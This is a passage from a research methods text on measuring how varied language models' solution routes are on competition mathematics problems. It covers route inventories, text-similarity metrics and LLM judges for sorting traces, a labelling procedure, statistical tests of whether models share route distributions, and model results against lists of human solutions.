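Each route in Yang and colleagues' inventory has a name, a summary of the method, its key steps and, where needed, notes on equivalent versions. Some problems also have a note on scope. For the number theory problem about *m*⁴ + 1, it tells coders to compare only how solutions find *m* once they have the prime 17. A test of convergence needs some further information. For the tower problem, a fuller record might look like this:

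| Field | Matching | Casework |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive step | Put the unused cube on top | Split by the colour of the unused cube |
| Checked solution | 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1260, with a proof that the pairing is exact | 280 + 420 + 560 = 1260 |
| Versions under the same label | Putting the unused cube at the bottom | Generating function |
| Difficulty | Success rate of each model when told to match | Success rate of each model when told to use cases |
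| Source and date | Who or what supplied the route, and when | Who or what supplied the route, and when |
| Known errors | Multiplying by 3 for the unused colour, which gives 3780 | Forgetting a case, which gives 700, 840 or 980 |

The test set should record difficulty separately for each route and model, because an overall success rate mostly reflects the default route. Lee and colleagues' third step already produces suitable data by counting the successes in eight attempts at each plan. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points for a plan that works half the time. Fifty attempts would reduce the standard error to about 7 points.

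The problem and each solution route need separate dates, since someone may post a new solution years after the contest. An older version of the problem may also exist in different notation. Wen and colleagues note that this happens even with problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that current search tools often miss such matches. The date on a contest paper is therefore only the latest date the problem could have become public.

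For each known error, the record should include the wrong answer it produces and whether anyone has observed the error or the researcher has only predicted it. Both errors in the table are predictions. The record should also include whether the prompt contained the multiple-choice options. None of 700, 840, 980 and 3780 is an option on the original paper, so a model given the options could detect its mistake and try again, and researchers would then underestimate how often the error occurs.

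## Sorting reasoning traces by route

Once each problem has a list of routes, researchers must decide which route each trace follows. Fifty traces from each of five models on each of 80 problems come to 20,000, too many for people to read, so most of the sorting has to be automatic. The simplest method is to measure how similar the texts are and treat similar solutions as one route. Lee and colleagues tested several versions of this method and found that they mostly measure how a solution is written.

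### Shared text and rewording

Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, even when they take different routes. All six solutions to the angle-bisector problem, where the bisector *CD* meets *AB* at *D*, start by showing that *D* divides *AB* into lengths of 5 and 4. Four then use a formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem (which links that length to the two pieces of *AB*), and one uses the law of cosines. The formula takes only the triangle's three sides, so the four solutions that use it never need the 5 and the 4. A text metric still gives this opening as much weight as the steps that differ.

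Lee and colleagues measured the shared text in 20 problems. For each word *w* they found *p*(*w*), the share of correct solutions to the problem that contain it. They then averaged this over the words of a solution *s* with *T* words,

$$r(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{w\in s}p(w),$$

and over all correct solutions to the problem. The median was 61.2%, so in a typical problem the average word of a solution appears in about three-fifths of the correct solutions. Ordinary words such as "the" contribute to this figure, so not all of it is shared set-up. But when Lee and colleagues split the problems at the median, two common metrics were much worse at separating routes in the half with more shared text. (Each half has only about ten problems.)

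Rewording causes the opposite error. Lee and colleagues rewrote each solution without changing its approach, for example by turning *y* = *mx* + *b* into *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0. Small changes like this made two solutions with the same approach further apart than two original solutions with different approaches. Changing the layout as well made little additional difference.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the metrics, since rewording would also make the different-approach pairs look less alike. But a similar problem arises when comparing models. Two models that follow the same route each write it in their own style, so text metrics could overstate how much the models differ. They could also understate how varied a single model is, since it may write two routes in the same style.

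### What the metrics can detect

Lee and colleagues tested five metrics. The last column below lists differences that could raise each score without a change of route.

| Metric | Calculation | Possible false signal |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram distance | 1 minus the share of short word sequences (here, pairs of adjacent words) that two solutions have in common | Rewording |
| Self-BLEU, reversed | Score each solution by how much of its wording appears in the others, average the scores, and subtract from 1 | Rewording |
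| Embedding distance | Turn each whole solution into a vector, and take 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors | Style and notation |
| Distinct equations | Number of different equations in a set of solutions, divided by the total number of equations | Rearranged algebra |
| Reasoning path divergence | Summarise each solution as a list of steps, and average the distance from each step of one to the nearest step of the other | Vaguer or more detailed summaries |

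Each test compared two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, one covering one more route than the other. A metric passed if it gave the set with more routes the higher score, so guessing would pass half the time. The metrics did well when the sets covered one and two routes. Their success rate fell substantially when the sets covered two and three routes, or three and four. The same pattern appeared on olympiad problems.

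Part of this drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs. The number of pairs that mix routes is zero if all four solutions follow one route, four if they split evenly between two, five if they cover three, and six if each follows a different route. Going from one route to two therefore adds four mixed pairs, while each later step adds only one, so a metric that averages over pairs has a quarter as much signal at those later steps.

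Lee and colleagues blame the metrics rather than the averaging, because the metrics also make many mistakes on single pairs. But the metrics succeeded about as often on single pairs as they did at telling one route from two, so the weaker signal probably explains some of the later drop. Either way, these metrics can suggest that a set contains more than one route, but they can't reliably count the routes.

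*Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the last metric in the table, which is designed for long traces. A language model first condenses each trace into three to five steps, with instructions to be specific about the method but abstract about the numbers. In a problem about two pipes filling a tank, "use a formula" would be too vague and "1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" too concrete, while "combine the two rates" would be about right. The metric then measures distance only from the shorter list of steps to the longer one. This keeps the score low when one trace is just a more detailed version of the other, but it can also miss a second route in the longer trace.

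To test reasoning path divergence, Ju and colleagues used it and several other methods to pick the most different pair of solutions to each of 100 problems. A separate language model then judged whether the two solutions used different strategies. It judged that they did on 53% of the problems for reasoning path divergence, compared with 48% for embeddings of summaries, 44% for a language model choosing the pair directly, 40% for embeddings of the full text and 27% for random choice.

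In Lee and colleagues' test on single pairs, reasoning path divergence did no better than counting shared word pairs. This is compatible with Ju and colleagues' result, because their test didn't include word overlap, and embeddings of the full text came last in both tests. The extra work of summarising and comparing steps has therefore not yet shown a clear benefit over simply counting shared word pairs.

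Ju and colleagues' figures also show how much the results depend on the judge. In an earlier check, a language model judged that all the solutions used essentially one strategy in 58% of the problems in the set from which the 100 were drawn. If that were right, only about 42% of the 100 should have a pair of solutions with different strategies, but reasoning path divergence found such a pair in 53%. The sample may have been unusual, but the two judges probably had different standards for what counts as a different strategy.

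### Language models as judges

A language model can read the argument and assign a route directly. Lee and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, sorted up to eight correct solutions at a time into groups. It then sorted one representative from each group, and every solution took its representative's final label. The prompt included a useful test: two methods usually belong together if one sentence explains why both work. Later steps can't separate two routes that the judge merged in the first round, since only one solution from each group goes forward.

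Lee and colleagues compared the judge with people on 80 pairs of solutions, four from each of 20 problems. Two annotators looked at each pair and decided whether the approach was the same. They agreed on 64 pairs, or 80%, and the researchers settled the other 16. The judge matched the final human labels on 68 pairs, or 85%. Claude Sonnet 5 also matched 68, but made its mistakes in different places:

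| Judge | Matches where annotators agreed (64 pairs) | Matches where annotators disagreed (16 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 |

GPT-5.2 was almost always right on the clear cases but scored below chance on the disputed ones. There were only 16 disputed pairs, so the low score could be luck, and some of those pairs may have no right answer. The 85% figure combines these very different results, and would probably be lower in a study with many borderline solutions.

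The annotators also found some subjects harder than others, agreeing on 91% of the pairs in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Lee and colleagues chose two same-approach and two different-approach pairs for each problem, so two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The human labels for counting problems, such as the tower problem, are therefore a fairly weak standard for testing a judge.

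Yang and colleagues gave their AI coders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, an easier task in one respect, because they supplied a list of known routes for each problem. They also supplied four examples coded by people. The coders labeled each of 924 solutions with a known route, "novel" or "uncertain", and judged separately whether the reasoning was valid and the result correct.

| Label | Agreement between AI coders | Cohen's kappa |
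|---|---|---|
| Route | 85.4% | 0.805 |
| Valid reasoning | 93.9% | 0.651 |
| Correct result | 99.6% | 0.950 |

The coders agreed more often on validity than on route, but kappa is lower for validity because they accepted most solutions. The figures imply that they would have agreed by chance about 83% of the time on validity and 25% on route.

The AI coders disagreed on at least one label for 184 solutions, and people decided those cases. People also checked a sample of solutions where the AI coders agreed, and their labels matched 84.7% of the 261 route labels in it. If the sample is typical, human review would change around a hundred of the agreed route labels in the full set, not far below the roughly 135 solutions where the AI coders disagreed about the route. Two AI coders, like two evaluators, can agree because they make the same mistake, so sending people only the disputed cases would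 miss all of these changes.

These figures come from short solutions, not raw traces. Yang and colleagues' coders saw a name for the strategy, a summary, the key steps and the answer, all written by the model that solved the problem. The name can be misleading. In the number theory problem about *m*⁴ + 1, Claude Opus 4.6 called its solution polynomial factorisation, but it found the roots modulo 17 and lifted them, so the coders labelled it as lifting. In a long trace, coders would first have to find the argument that the solution depends on.

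### More than one argument in a trace

One way to find that argument is to work backwards from the final answer. For each passage, the coder checks whether the trace would still contain a complete argument for the answer without it. Of the angle-bisector solutions, the four that use the bisector formula would still be complete without the calculation of the lengths 5 and 4, but the other two would not, because Stewart's theorem and the law of cosines both use those lengths here.

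This test concerns only the written argument. A failed attempt may have influenced what the model wrote next, even if the final argument doesn't use it. Coders should therefore record passages that fail the test.

**Abandoned attempts.** Claude's solution to the number theory problem has a long false start. It takes 7 as a root modulo 17, fails to lift it, then finds that 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 4 instead of 16. After more trouble with the same root-finding method, it checks candidates directly and gets 2, 8, 9 and 15. The lifting that follows determines the route, so the false start doesn't change the label. A coder should record a false start like this as an error or change within a route. If a model switches to a different route, the coder should label the answer by the later route and list the first as abandoned.

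Searching for phrases such as "another approach" won't reliably find changes of approach in a trace. Lee and colleagues trained one model to write three different approaches to each problem, and another to write one approach in three formats. When they asked both for a single solution, the second model used such phrases about 70% as often as the first. Some of these phrases may have marked real changes, but a coder has to read the passage to find out.

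**Routes used as checks.** If a trace gets 1260 by casework and then confirms it by matching, either argument would be enough on its own. A simple rule is to label the answer by the argument that reached it first and record the other as a check. The coder should also record which route the final write-up presents, since it may present only the matching argument.

Checking an answer can also change it. Yang and colleagues print a solution by Claude to the problem about two triangles in a hexagon. Claude subtracts three corners from the larger triangle and gets 15√3/32, which is correct. It then tries to verify this with the shoelace formula, which calculates an area from the coordinates of the corners, but uses some wrong corners and gets 7√3/16. It finally answers 3√3/8 without deriving it. Yang and colleagues present this as a correct answer with invalid reasoning, but the final answer is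 wrong, and they list Claude as failing the problem under this prompt in their results. It would be useful to record that subtraction gave the correct answer, that the shoelace check failed, and that no complete argument supports the final answer.

**Mixed routes.** Some answers use two methods and would fail without either. Yang and colleagues' dominant-step rule works best if coders decide in advance which stage determines the label. For the angle-bisector problem, they could sensibly label the method used to find *CD*, since every solution finds the lengths 5 and 4 in the same way. Where no stage clearly dominates, a "mixed" label that names both routes is better than an arbitrary choice.

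A trace can follow a recognisable route to the correct answer and still contain an invalid step. Suppose a model numbers the nine cubes in the tower problem, counts 9 × 8 × … × 2 = 362,880 towers of eight, and divides by 2!3!4! = 288 to get 1260. The division works because every colour pattern comes from exactly 288 numbered towers, whichever colour is left out, but a trace that never says so has a gap. Yang and colleagues' instructions treat an unsupported claim as invalid, so their coders should mark such a trace invalid despite its correct answer. Coders should also note whether the problem is a missing reason or a false statement.

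Coders need to label the routes of incorrect traces too. Lee and colleagues sorted only correct solutions, which suits a study of variety but can give a distorted picture of how often a model uses each route. For example, a model might use matching and casework equally often, but succeed 90% of the time with matching and 45% with casework. Two-thirds of its correct traces would use matching. Without the incorrect traces, researchers also couldn't tell whether models that use the same route make the same errors.

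### A labelling procedure

The procedure proposed below combines these rules with the AI coders and human checks from the two studies. A pilot study should test it before anyone relies on its results.

1. Write down the known routes and the rules for mixed solutions before collecting traces. Include "new route", "mixed" and "uncertain" as possible labels.
2. Remove model names and any mention of the developer. Have a model that is not in the study divide each trace into separate arguments, then summarise each one in a standard form. Keep the original trace so that people can check the summary.
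3. Mark each argument as the source of the answer, a check or an abandoned attempt, and record any invalid steps.
4. Give the summaries in random order to two AI coders from different developers, neither of which is in the study. Include some traces twice to see whether a coder gives the same label both times.
5. Have people label all disputed cases and a random sample of agreed ones, without seeing the AI labels. The sample should cover every model and type of problem.

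The trace has to be divided before it is summarised, because a three-to-five-step summary of the whole trace, as in Ju and colleagues' method, could easily leave out a failed attempt or a check.

Removing names may not hide a model's identity, since a classifier can often tell which model wrote a trace. Summarising each trace in a standard format should remove some of the clues. Researchers can test this by asking the coders to guess the model. If they do better than chance, their labels could still reflect what they expect of that model. Keeping the tested models out of the coding is also safer. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 was both tested and used as a coder, so it labelled its own solutions.

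The human sample makes it possible to estimate how label errors affect the final result. Let *s* be the share of same-route pairs that the coders correctly call the same, and *t* the share of different-route pairs that they correctly call different. If two models really share a route with probability *p*, the coders will report

$$o=ps+(1-p)(1-t),$$

and solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{o+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

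Researchers need both *s* and *t*, because judges with the same overall accuracy can err in opposite directions. If two models share a route half the time, a judge that tends to merge routes (*s* = 0.95, *t* = 0.75) would yield a shared-route rate of 60%, while one that tends to split them (*s* = 0.75, *t* = 0.95) would yield 40%. Both judges would score 85% on a test with equal numbers of same-route and different-route pairs. Lee and colleagues' 85% therefore doesn't show whether their judge makes models look more or less alike than they are.

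Estimating *s* and *t* takes a fairly large sample. With 80 pairs, an estimate of 85% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and probably more when several pairs come from the same problem. Getting each rate to within 5 points would take about 200 same-route pairs and 200 different-route pairs. The correction also assumes that the human labels are right and that the error rates are the same for every pair of models and every type of problem. Since annotators agreed much less often on geometry and counting than on algebra, researchers should estimate the rates separately for each subject.

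## Measuring spread and testing whether models share a route distribution

Once coders have labelled the traces for an item, each model has a count for every route. Dividing the counts by the number of traces gives the model's route distribution. Take an item with three routes and 20 invented traces from each of three models:

| Model | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
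| A | 18 | 2 | 0 | (0.90, 0.10, 0) |
| B | 17 | 2 | 1 | (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) |
| C | 8 | 7 | 5 | (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) |

A route distribution describes a model under one prompt and one set of sampling settings. *The Invisible Lottery* (Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler, 2026), a study of which algorithms models choose when they write programs, uses this definition and estimates the distribution from repeated runs under fixed conditions.

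### Spread within one model

The entropy of a distribution *p* is

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where unused routes contribute nothing. It is zero if the model always takes one route, and ln *k* if the model divides its traces evenly over *k* routes. The exponential of the entropy is easier to read, because it gives the number of equally common routes that would produce the same entropy. That number is 1.38 for A, 1.68 for B and 2.95 for C.

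A second measure is cov@*N*, the expected number of distinct routes in *N* traces. If a model has *M* traces on an item and *nᵢ* of them follow route *i*, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{cov@}N=\sum_i\left[1-\binom{M-n_i}{N}\bigg/\binom{M}{N}\right].$$

The ratio is the chance that a random selection of *N* traces misses route *i*. Any five of A's traces include route 1, because only two take another route. They miss route 2 if all five come from the other 18, which has probability 8568/15,504 = 0.553. So cov@5 for A is 1 + 0.447 = 1.45, compared with 1.70 for B and 2.67 for C. Lee and colleagues apply this estimator, with *N* = 16, to the correct solutions among 64 samples per problem.

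Both measures need route labels. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), needs only a similarity between each pair of traces. Put the similarities of *n* traces into a matrix *K*, with 1 on the diagonal, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. These add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and the score is

$$\text{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_j\lambda_j\ln\lambda_j\right).$$

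The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the traces are identical, to *n*, when they are completely dissimilar. If the similarity is 1 for two traces on the same route and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues are the route shares, and the score equals the exponential of their ordinary entropy. Graded similarities allow for related routes. Two equally common routes with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as 1.75 routes instead of 2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, a family of effective counts from ecology that differ in how much weight they give to rare species.

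When similarity is computed from text, differences in style again count as diversity. Suppose ten traces all follow one route, but differences in wording give each pair a similarity of 0.8. Their Vendi score is 2.4, and fifty such traces would score 3.5, although both sets contain a single route. The score therefore depends on the number of traces. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026), a study of programs, uses equal numbers of solutions when it compares pools from several models with human solutions.

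### Overlap between two models

If models with distributions *p* and *q* each produce one trace independently, the same-route probability is

$$S(p,q)=\sum_i p_iq_i.$$

For A and B it is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.775. For A and C it is 0.36 + 0.035 + 0 = 0.395.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. It compares the entropy of their average with the average of their entropies:

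$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}\right].$$

Dividing by ln 2 scales it to run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for models with no route in common. The scaled value is 0.026 for A and B, and 0.25 for A and C.

Two models can have the same route distribution and still take different routes most of the time. If both spread their traces evenly over three routes, their divergence is 0, but their same-route probability is only 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. C's traces are spread almost this evenly. Two independent traces from C take the same route with probability 0.345, which is less than the 0.395 for a trace from A and a trace from C, because A nearly always takes C's most common route.

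Comparing models with themselves separates the two ideas. The identity

$$\frac{S(p,p)+S(q,q)}{2}-S(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$$

states that the average agreement within models exceeds the agreement between them by exactly half the squared distance between the distributions. For A and B the gap is 0.0025, so on these figures a trace from B matches a trace from A about as often as either model matches itself. For A and C the gap is 0.19. (When estimating agreement within a model, researchers should leave out pairs that match a trace with itself. This lowers A's figure from 0.82 to 0.81 and C's from 0.345 to 0.31.)

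The same-route probability is more useful to someone who wants a second opinion based on a different argument. The divergence is better for testing whether training has given two models the same habits.

### Testing for a difference on one item

Two samples from the same distribution rarely have identical counts. With three routes and 20 traces per model, the estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence between two such samples averages about 0.036, by a large-sample approximation. The 0.026 for A and B is below that average, so it is no evidence of a difference.

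A chi-square test of homogeneity compares the observed counts with those expected if both models shared one distribution, adding up (observed − expected)²/expected over the table. A and C together have 26, 9 and 5 traces on the three routes, so the expected counts for each model are 13, 4.5 and 2.5. The statistic is 11.6 with two degrees of freedom. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the models share a distribution, is 0.003. This p-value relies on an approximation that is doubtful when expected counts fall below about 5, as four of the six do here.

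Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It adds up the probabilities of all tables that have the same row and column totals as the observed table and are no more likely than it. The resulting p-value is 0.002 for A and C. It is 1 for A and B, since no table with the same totals is more likely than theirs.

A permutation test follows the same logic and works with any statistic. The researcher pools the 40 traces, then shuffles the model names and recalculates the divergence several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the observed one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies such a test to the meaning of model outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whole texts, over sets of 25 prompts, to detect whether someone has compressed, fine-tuned or replaced a model. A test on whole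 texts would also detect differences in style, so a comparison of routes should use the route labels.

### Combining many items

Testing each of 80 items at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms even if the models had identical distributions on all of them. The right correction for multiple testing depends on the research question.

A researcher can test whether two models differ on any item by adding up the divergences over all items and running one permutation test on the total. The shuffling must stay within items, since labels defined for one problem have no meaning in another.

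Finding *which* items differ requires a separate test for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 80, giving a threshold of 0.000625, which the result for A and C would not meet. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the items it flags. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/80, then flags the *k* items with the smallest p-values. A p-value of 0.0021 would pass if at least three other items had values as small, since the threshold for the fourth is 0.0025.

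A hierarchical model estimates the typical size of the differences instead of testing for them. One version that works with local labels is

$$p_{jm}\sim\text{Dirichlet}(\kappa\,\mu_j),$$

where *pⱼₘ* is model *m*'s route distribution on item *j*, *μⱼ* is an average distribution for that item, and *κ* determines how closely models follow it. For a route with an average share of 80%, *κ* = 5 means that individual models' shares have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and *κ* = 100 means about 4 points. Every item has its own *μⱼ*, so route names need not match across items, but all the items contribute to the estimate of *κ*. Assuming one value of *κ* could hide a subject in which models diverge more, so a larger study might estimate it separately for geometry, combinatorics and so on.

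### Showing that two distributions are close

The p-value of 1 for A and B doesn't show that they have the same distribution. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of taking route 1 and another has a 70% chance, and both otherwise take route 2. With 20 traces from each, Fisher's test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 24% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 70 traces per model. A study with few traces can therefore miss a difference between almost any two models. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* likewise warns that a non-significant result from its own test doesn't mean the distributions are identical.

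An equivalence test reverses the hypotheses. The researcher chooses a tolerance *ε* in advance, and the test starts from the assumption that the distributions are at least that far apart:

$$H_0:\ d(p,q)\ge\varepsilon\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ d(p,q)<\varepsilon.$$

Rejecting *H₀* is evidence that the models are close, and having too few traces now makes that conclusion harder to reach. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes the simplest version, which uses one test to rule out a difference below the lower limit and another to rule out a difference above the upper limit. At the 5% level, this means checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those limits. The share of route 1 is 5 points higher for A than for B, with an approximate 90% interval from −12 to 22 points, so the traces support equivalence within 25 points on that route but not within 15.

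Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, provide a test that covers all the routes at once. The distance can be the largest difference in any route's share, which is 0.05 for A and B, or the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.10. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the observed distance between the two samples.
2. If it is below *ε*, find the pair of distributions exactly *ε* apart that fits the counts best. Otherwise keep the observed shares.
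3. Simulate many new pairs of samples from those distributions and calculate the distance for each.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent if the observed distance is smaller than the lowest 5% of the simulated ones.

The mathematical guarantee applies to large samples and to routes that both models have some chance of taking. With 20 traces, A's zero count on route 3 is a reason for caution. The test is also conservative in some cases, such as when two routes tie for the largest difference, so it declares equivalence less often than the 5% level allows.

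The sum of absolute differences makes it easier to choose a tolerance, because replacing one model with another changes the same-route probability with any third model by at most half that sum. If the sum is 0.2, the probability changes by at most 0.1. For A and B the limit is 0.05, and swapping one for the other changes the probability with C only from 0.395 to 0.3875.

A tighter tolerance requires more traces. If two models both take their main route 90% of the time, about 70 traces per model give an 80% chance of showing that the shares are within 15 points of each other. A tolerance of 10 points requires about 155 per model. The average distance over many items can also be small even when the models take opposite routes on a few of them, so a claim of equivalence should state whether it concerns the average or every item.

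### More traces or more items

Extra traces from one model on one problem improve only the estimate for that problem. Suppose the true same-route probability varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 20 traces per model estimate it with a standard error of 0.1 on each problem. The average over 80 problems then has a standard error of 0.035. Collecting 200 traces per model on each problem would reduce this only to 0.034, while doubling the number of problems would reduce it to 0.025.

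Yang and colleagues resample whole problems when they calculate confidence intervals for the gap between models and humans. Treating all 1,600 traces from each model as independent evidence about mathematics in general would make the result look far too precise.

Repeated traces may also be near-duplicates. Narula and colleagues tested five of their 15 model configurations with five runs per prompt at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from sampling. All five runs received the same label for about 79% of the 5,674 combinations of model and prompt. The other 21.1% received more than one label, so temperature 0 does not make a model fully predictable. Five identical results at temperature 0 are weak evidence of how the model behaves at the settings people normally use, so studies should report the temperature and compare models at similar temperatures.

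With five runs per prompt, an algorithm's share can also change only in steps of 20 points, so any change exceeds the 15 points that Narula and colleagues require to count an effect of the prompt. Their main statistic is the largest difference among several prompts, which makes chance differences more likely. If a model chose an algorithm independently with probability 0.9 under each of four prompts, five runs per prompt would show a gap of at least 20 points about 87% of the time. Real runs at temperature 0 vary less than this, and Narula and colleagues also made 240 additional runs with more repetitions per prompt. Still, small effects in the five-run data need to be compared with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

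### Wrong labels and wrong answers

Collecting more traces doesn't remove errors in the labels. Narula and colleagues' classifier, which recognises algorithms from the structure of the code, agreed with the validation labels on 87% of 100 programs. They treat the remaining 13% as random noise that adds a standard error of about 5 points to a share based on 40 runs, but such errors also shift the estimate. If two models always take the same route and coders assign 13% of the traces to one wrong route, the measured same-route probability is 0.87² + 0.13² = 0.77 however many traces the study collects, which is almost the same as the figure for A and B, whose routes do vary.

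If coders mislabel both models' solutions at the same rates, the errors mainly make a test of homogeneity less sensitive. If they mislabel one model's solutions more often, the test can show a difference that doesn't exist.

Keeping only correct traces can also create a false difference. Two models may choose routes at the same rates, but if one of them succeeds less often on a route, that route will be rarer among its correct traces. Narula and colleagues report results both for all programs and for those that passed the tests. In one of their tasks, a prompt with an academic persona led GPT-5 to attempt matrix exponentiation, a fast but intricate method, in four of five runs. None of the code passed the tests, so this preference would not have appeared in an analysis of correct programs alone.

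Measures of spread involve the same choice. Lee and colleagues calculate the number of routes in *N* correct solutions. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead draws *k* of 32 responses, right or wrong, and counts the strategies among the correct ones. Suppose one model gets all 32 responses right and another gets only 8 right, with each model's correct responses split equally between two routes. Four correct solutions contain 1.90 routes on average for the first model and 1.97 for the second. Four responses of any kind contain 1.90 correct routes on average for the first and 0.86 for the second. Yeo and colleagues' measure is useful for estimating what a fixed number of attempts will yield, but it combines accuracy with variety.

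Lee and colleagues' measure has a drawback too, because they keep only the problems on which every version of their smaller model produced at least 16 correct solutions. Their results on variety therefore leave out the harder problems.

### Routes that have not appeared yet

A may sometimes take route 3 even though none of its traces used it. A model that takes a route 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not using it in 20 traces, so the data can't rule out a share as high as about 14%.

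Ecologists have estimators for species that a survey missed, and these also apply to routes. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next trace will follow an unseen route is

$$\hat u=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where *f₁* is the number of routes seen exactly once in *n* traces. The Chao1 estimator uses *f₁* and *f₂*, the number seen exactly twice, to estimate how many routes there are in total:

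$$\hat R=R_{\text{seen}}+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

(If *f₂* is zero, *f₁*(*f₁* − 1)/2 replaces the last fraction.) B has one route seen once and one seen twice, so the estimates are 1/20 = 5% and 3 + 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 3.5 routes. For A, they are 0% and 2 routes. Chao1 is best read as a lower limit because a sample gives little information about very rare routes.

Both estimates depend heavily on routes seen only once, which are also the most likely to be mistakes. If coders wrongly label one of C's traces as a new route, the estimated chance of another unseen route rises from zero to 5%. People should therefore check every label that occurs only once before using these formulas.

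A single query can miss many of the strategies a model can produce. Yang and colleagues used the multiple-strategy prompt three times on 20 problems, and the total number of strategies rose from 144 to 167 and then 177. These totals must count a strategy once for each model that found it, since the 20 problems have only 55 human strategies and the models found about 50 new ones in the entire study. DeepSeek recovered 28 of the 55 human strategies on the first run, 36 after two and 38 after three. The gains were shrinking, but the first run alone missed at least ten human strategies that DeepSeek could produce.

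### Choosing a baseline

Whether a same-route probability of 0.775 is high depends on the value expected if models had no special tendency to converge. The simplest baseline assumes that solvers choose uniformly among *k* routes, which gives 1/*k*, or 0.33 for three routes. This baseline is easy to exceed, and it changes with the number of routes the researcher lists. Adding an obscure fourth route lowers it to 0.25, which makes the models seem to converge more strongly even though their traces are the same.

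The share of people who take each route is a better comparison for claims that models vary less than people. If 80%, 15% and 5% of people took the three routes, two people chosen at random would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665. A and B would then agree only slightly more often than two people do, and A and C would agree much less often. Lists of posted solutions can't show what share of people take each route.

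Competition programs are a more promising source, because sites store large numbers of submissions. Jangra and Muresan found a correlation of 0.695 between how strongly models favoured one of two algorithms and how popular it was among human solutions. Some of the agreement between models may therefore reflect a preference that people also have. Their data are limited as a baseline because they include only correct submissions. One step in building the dataset also selects programs that are very different from one another, so shares calculated from them would look more even than the true ones.

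A third baseline allows for the fact that some routes are easier than others. If a solver succeeds on route *i* with probability *sᵢ* when told to use it, the expected share could be

$$w_i=\frac{s_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j s_j^{\beta}}.$$

With success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, *β* = 0 gives uniform choice and a same-route probability of 0.33. Setting *β* = 1 gives 0.39, which is about the figure for A and C, and *β* = 3 gives 0.61. As *β* grows, the solver takes the easiest route more often and the probability approaches 1, so almost any amount of agreement is compatible with some preference for easy routes. This baseline is informative only if researchers fix *β* in advance or estimate it on one set of problems and test it on another.

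## What models do on competition mathematics with several known solutions

Yang and colleagues coded 80 contest problems and tested how many of the known routes GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 could find when asked. Each model answered every problem under both the plain prompt and the multiple-strategy prompt. All four developers have since released newer models, which may find more routes.

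| Model | Solved, one solution requested | Solved, several requested | Human routes found (of 217) | Valid routes not on the human list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 80 | 150 (69.1%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 | 78 | 130 (59.9%) | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 77 | 128 (59.0%) | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 69 | 100 (46.1%) | 10 |

A model can evidently solve nearly every problem and still miss many of the ways to solve them. Even counting new routes, Gemini produced 0.41 fewer routes per problem than the human list contains (95% interval 0.20 to 0.64), and Claude produced 1.34 fewer (1.06 to 1.63).

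The human list pools the work of many people who had years to add to it, while each model answered once and was told to keep every strategy concise. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models can find fewer routes than a good contestant. Together, the models produced 225 routes, slightly more than the human list contains.

Some of Claude's shortfall comes from wrong answers. It solved seven fewer problems when it had to give several solutions, and it was the only model with a statistically significant change (p = 0.04). Four of the problems it no longer solved are in geometry. They account for 13 of the 53 human routes in that subject, and Claude got no credit for any of them. It found 16 of the other 40 (40%), still below the 49 to 64% that the other models found across all of geometry.

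### Differences between subjects

| Subject | Human routes | Found by a single model | Found by at least one model | New valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 68–78% | 97% | 3 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 40–58% | 74% | 20 |
| Geometry | 53 | 30–64% | 72% | 7 |
| Number theory | 45 | 42–69% | 82% | 4 |
| Probability | 39 | 54–79% | 82% | 16 |

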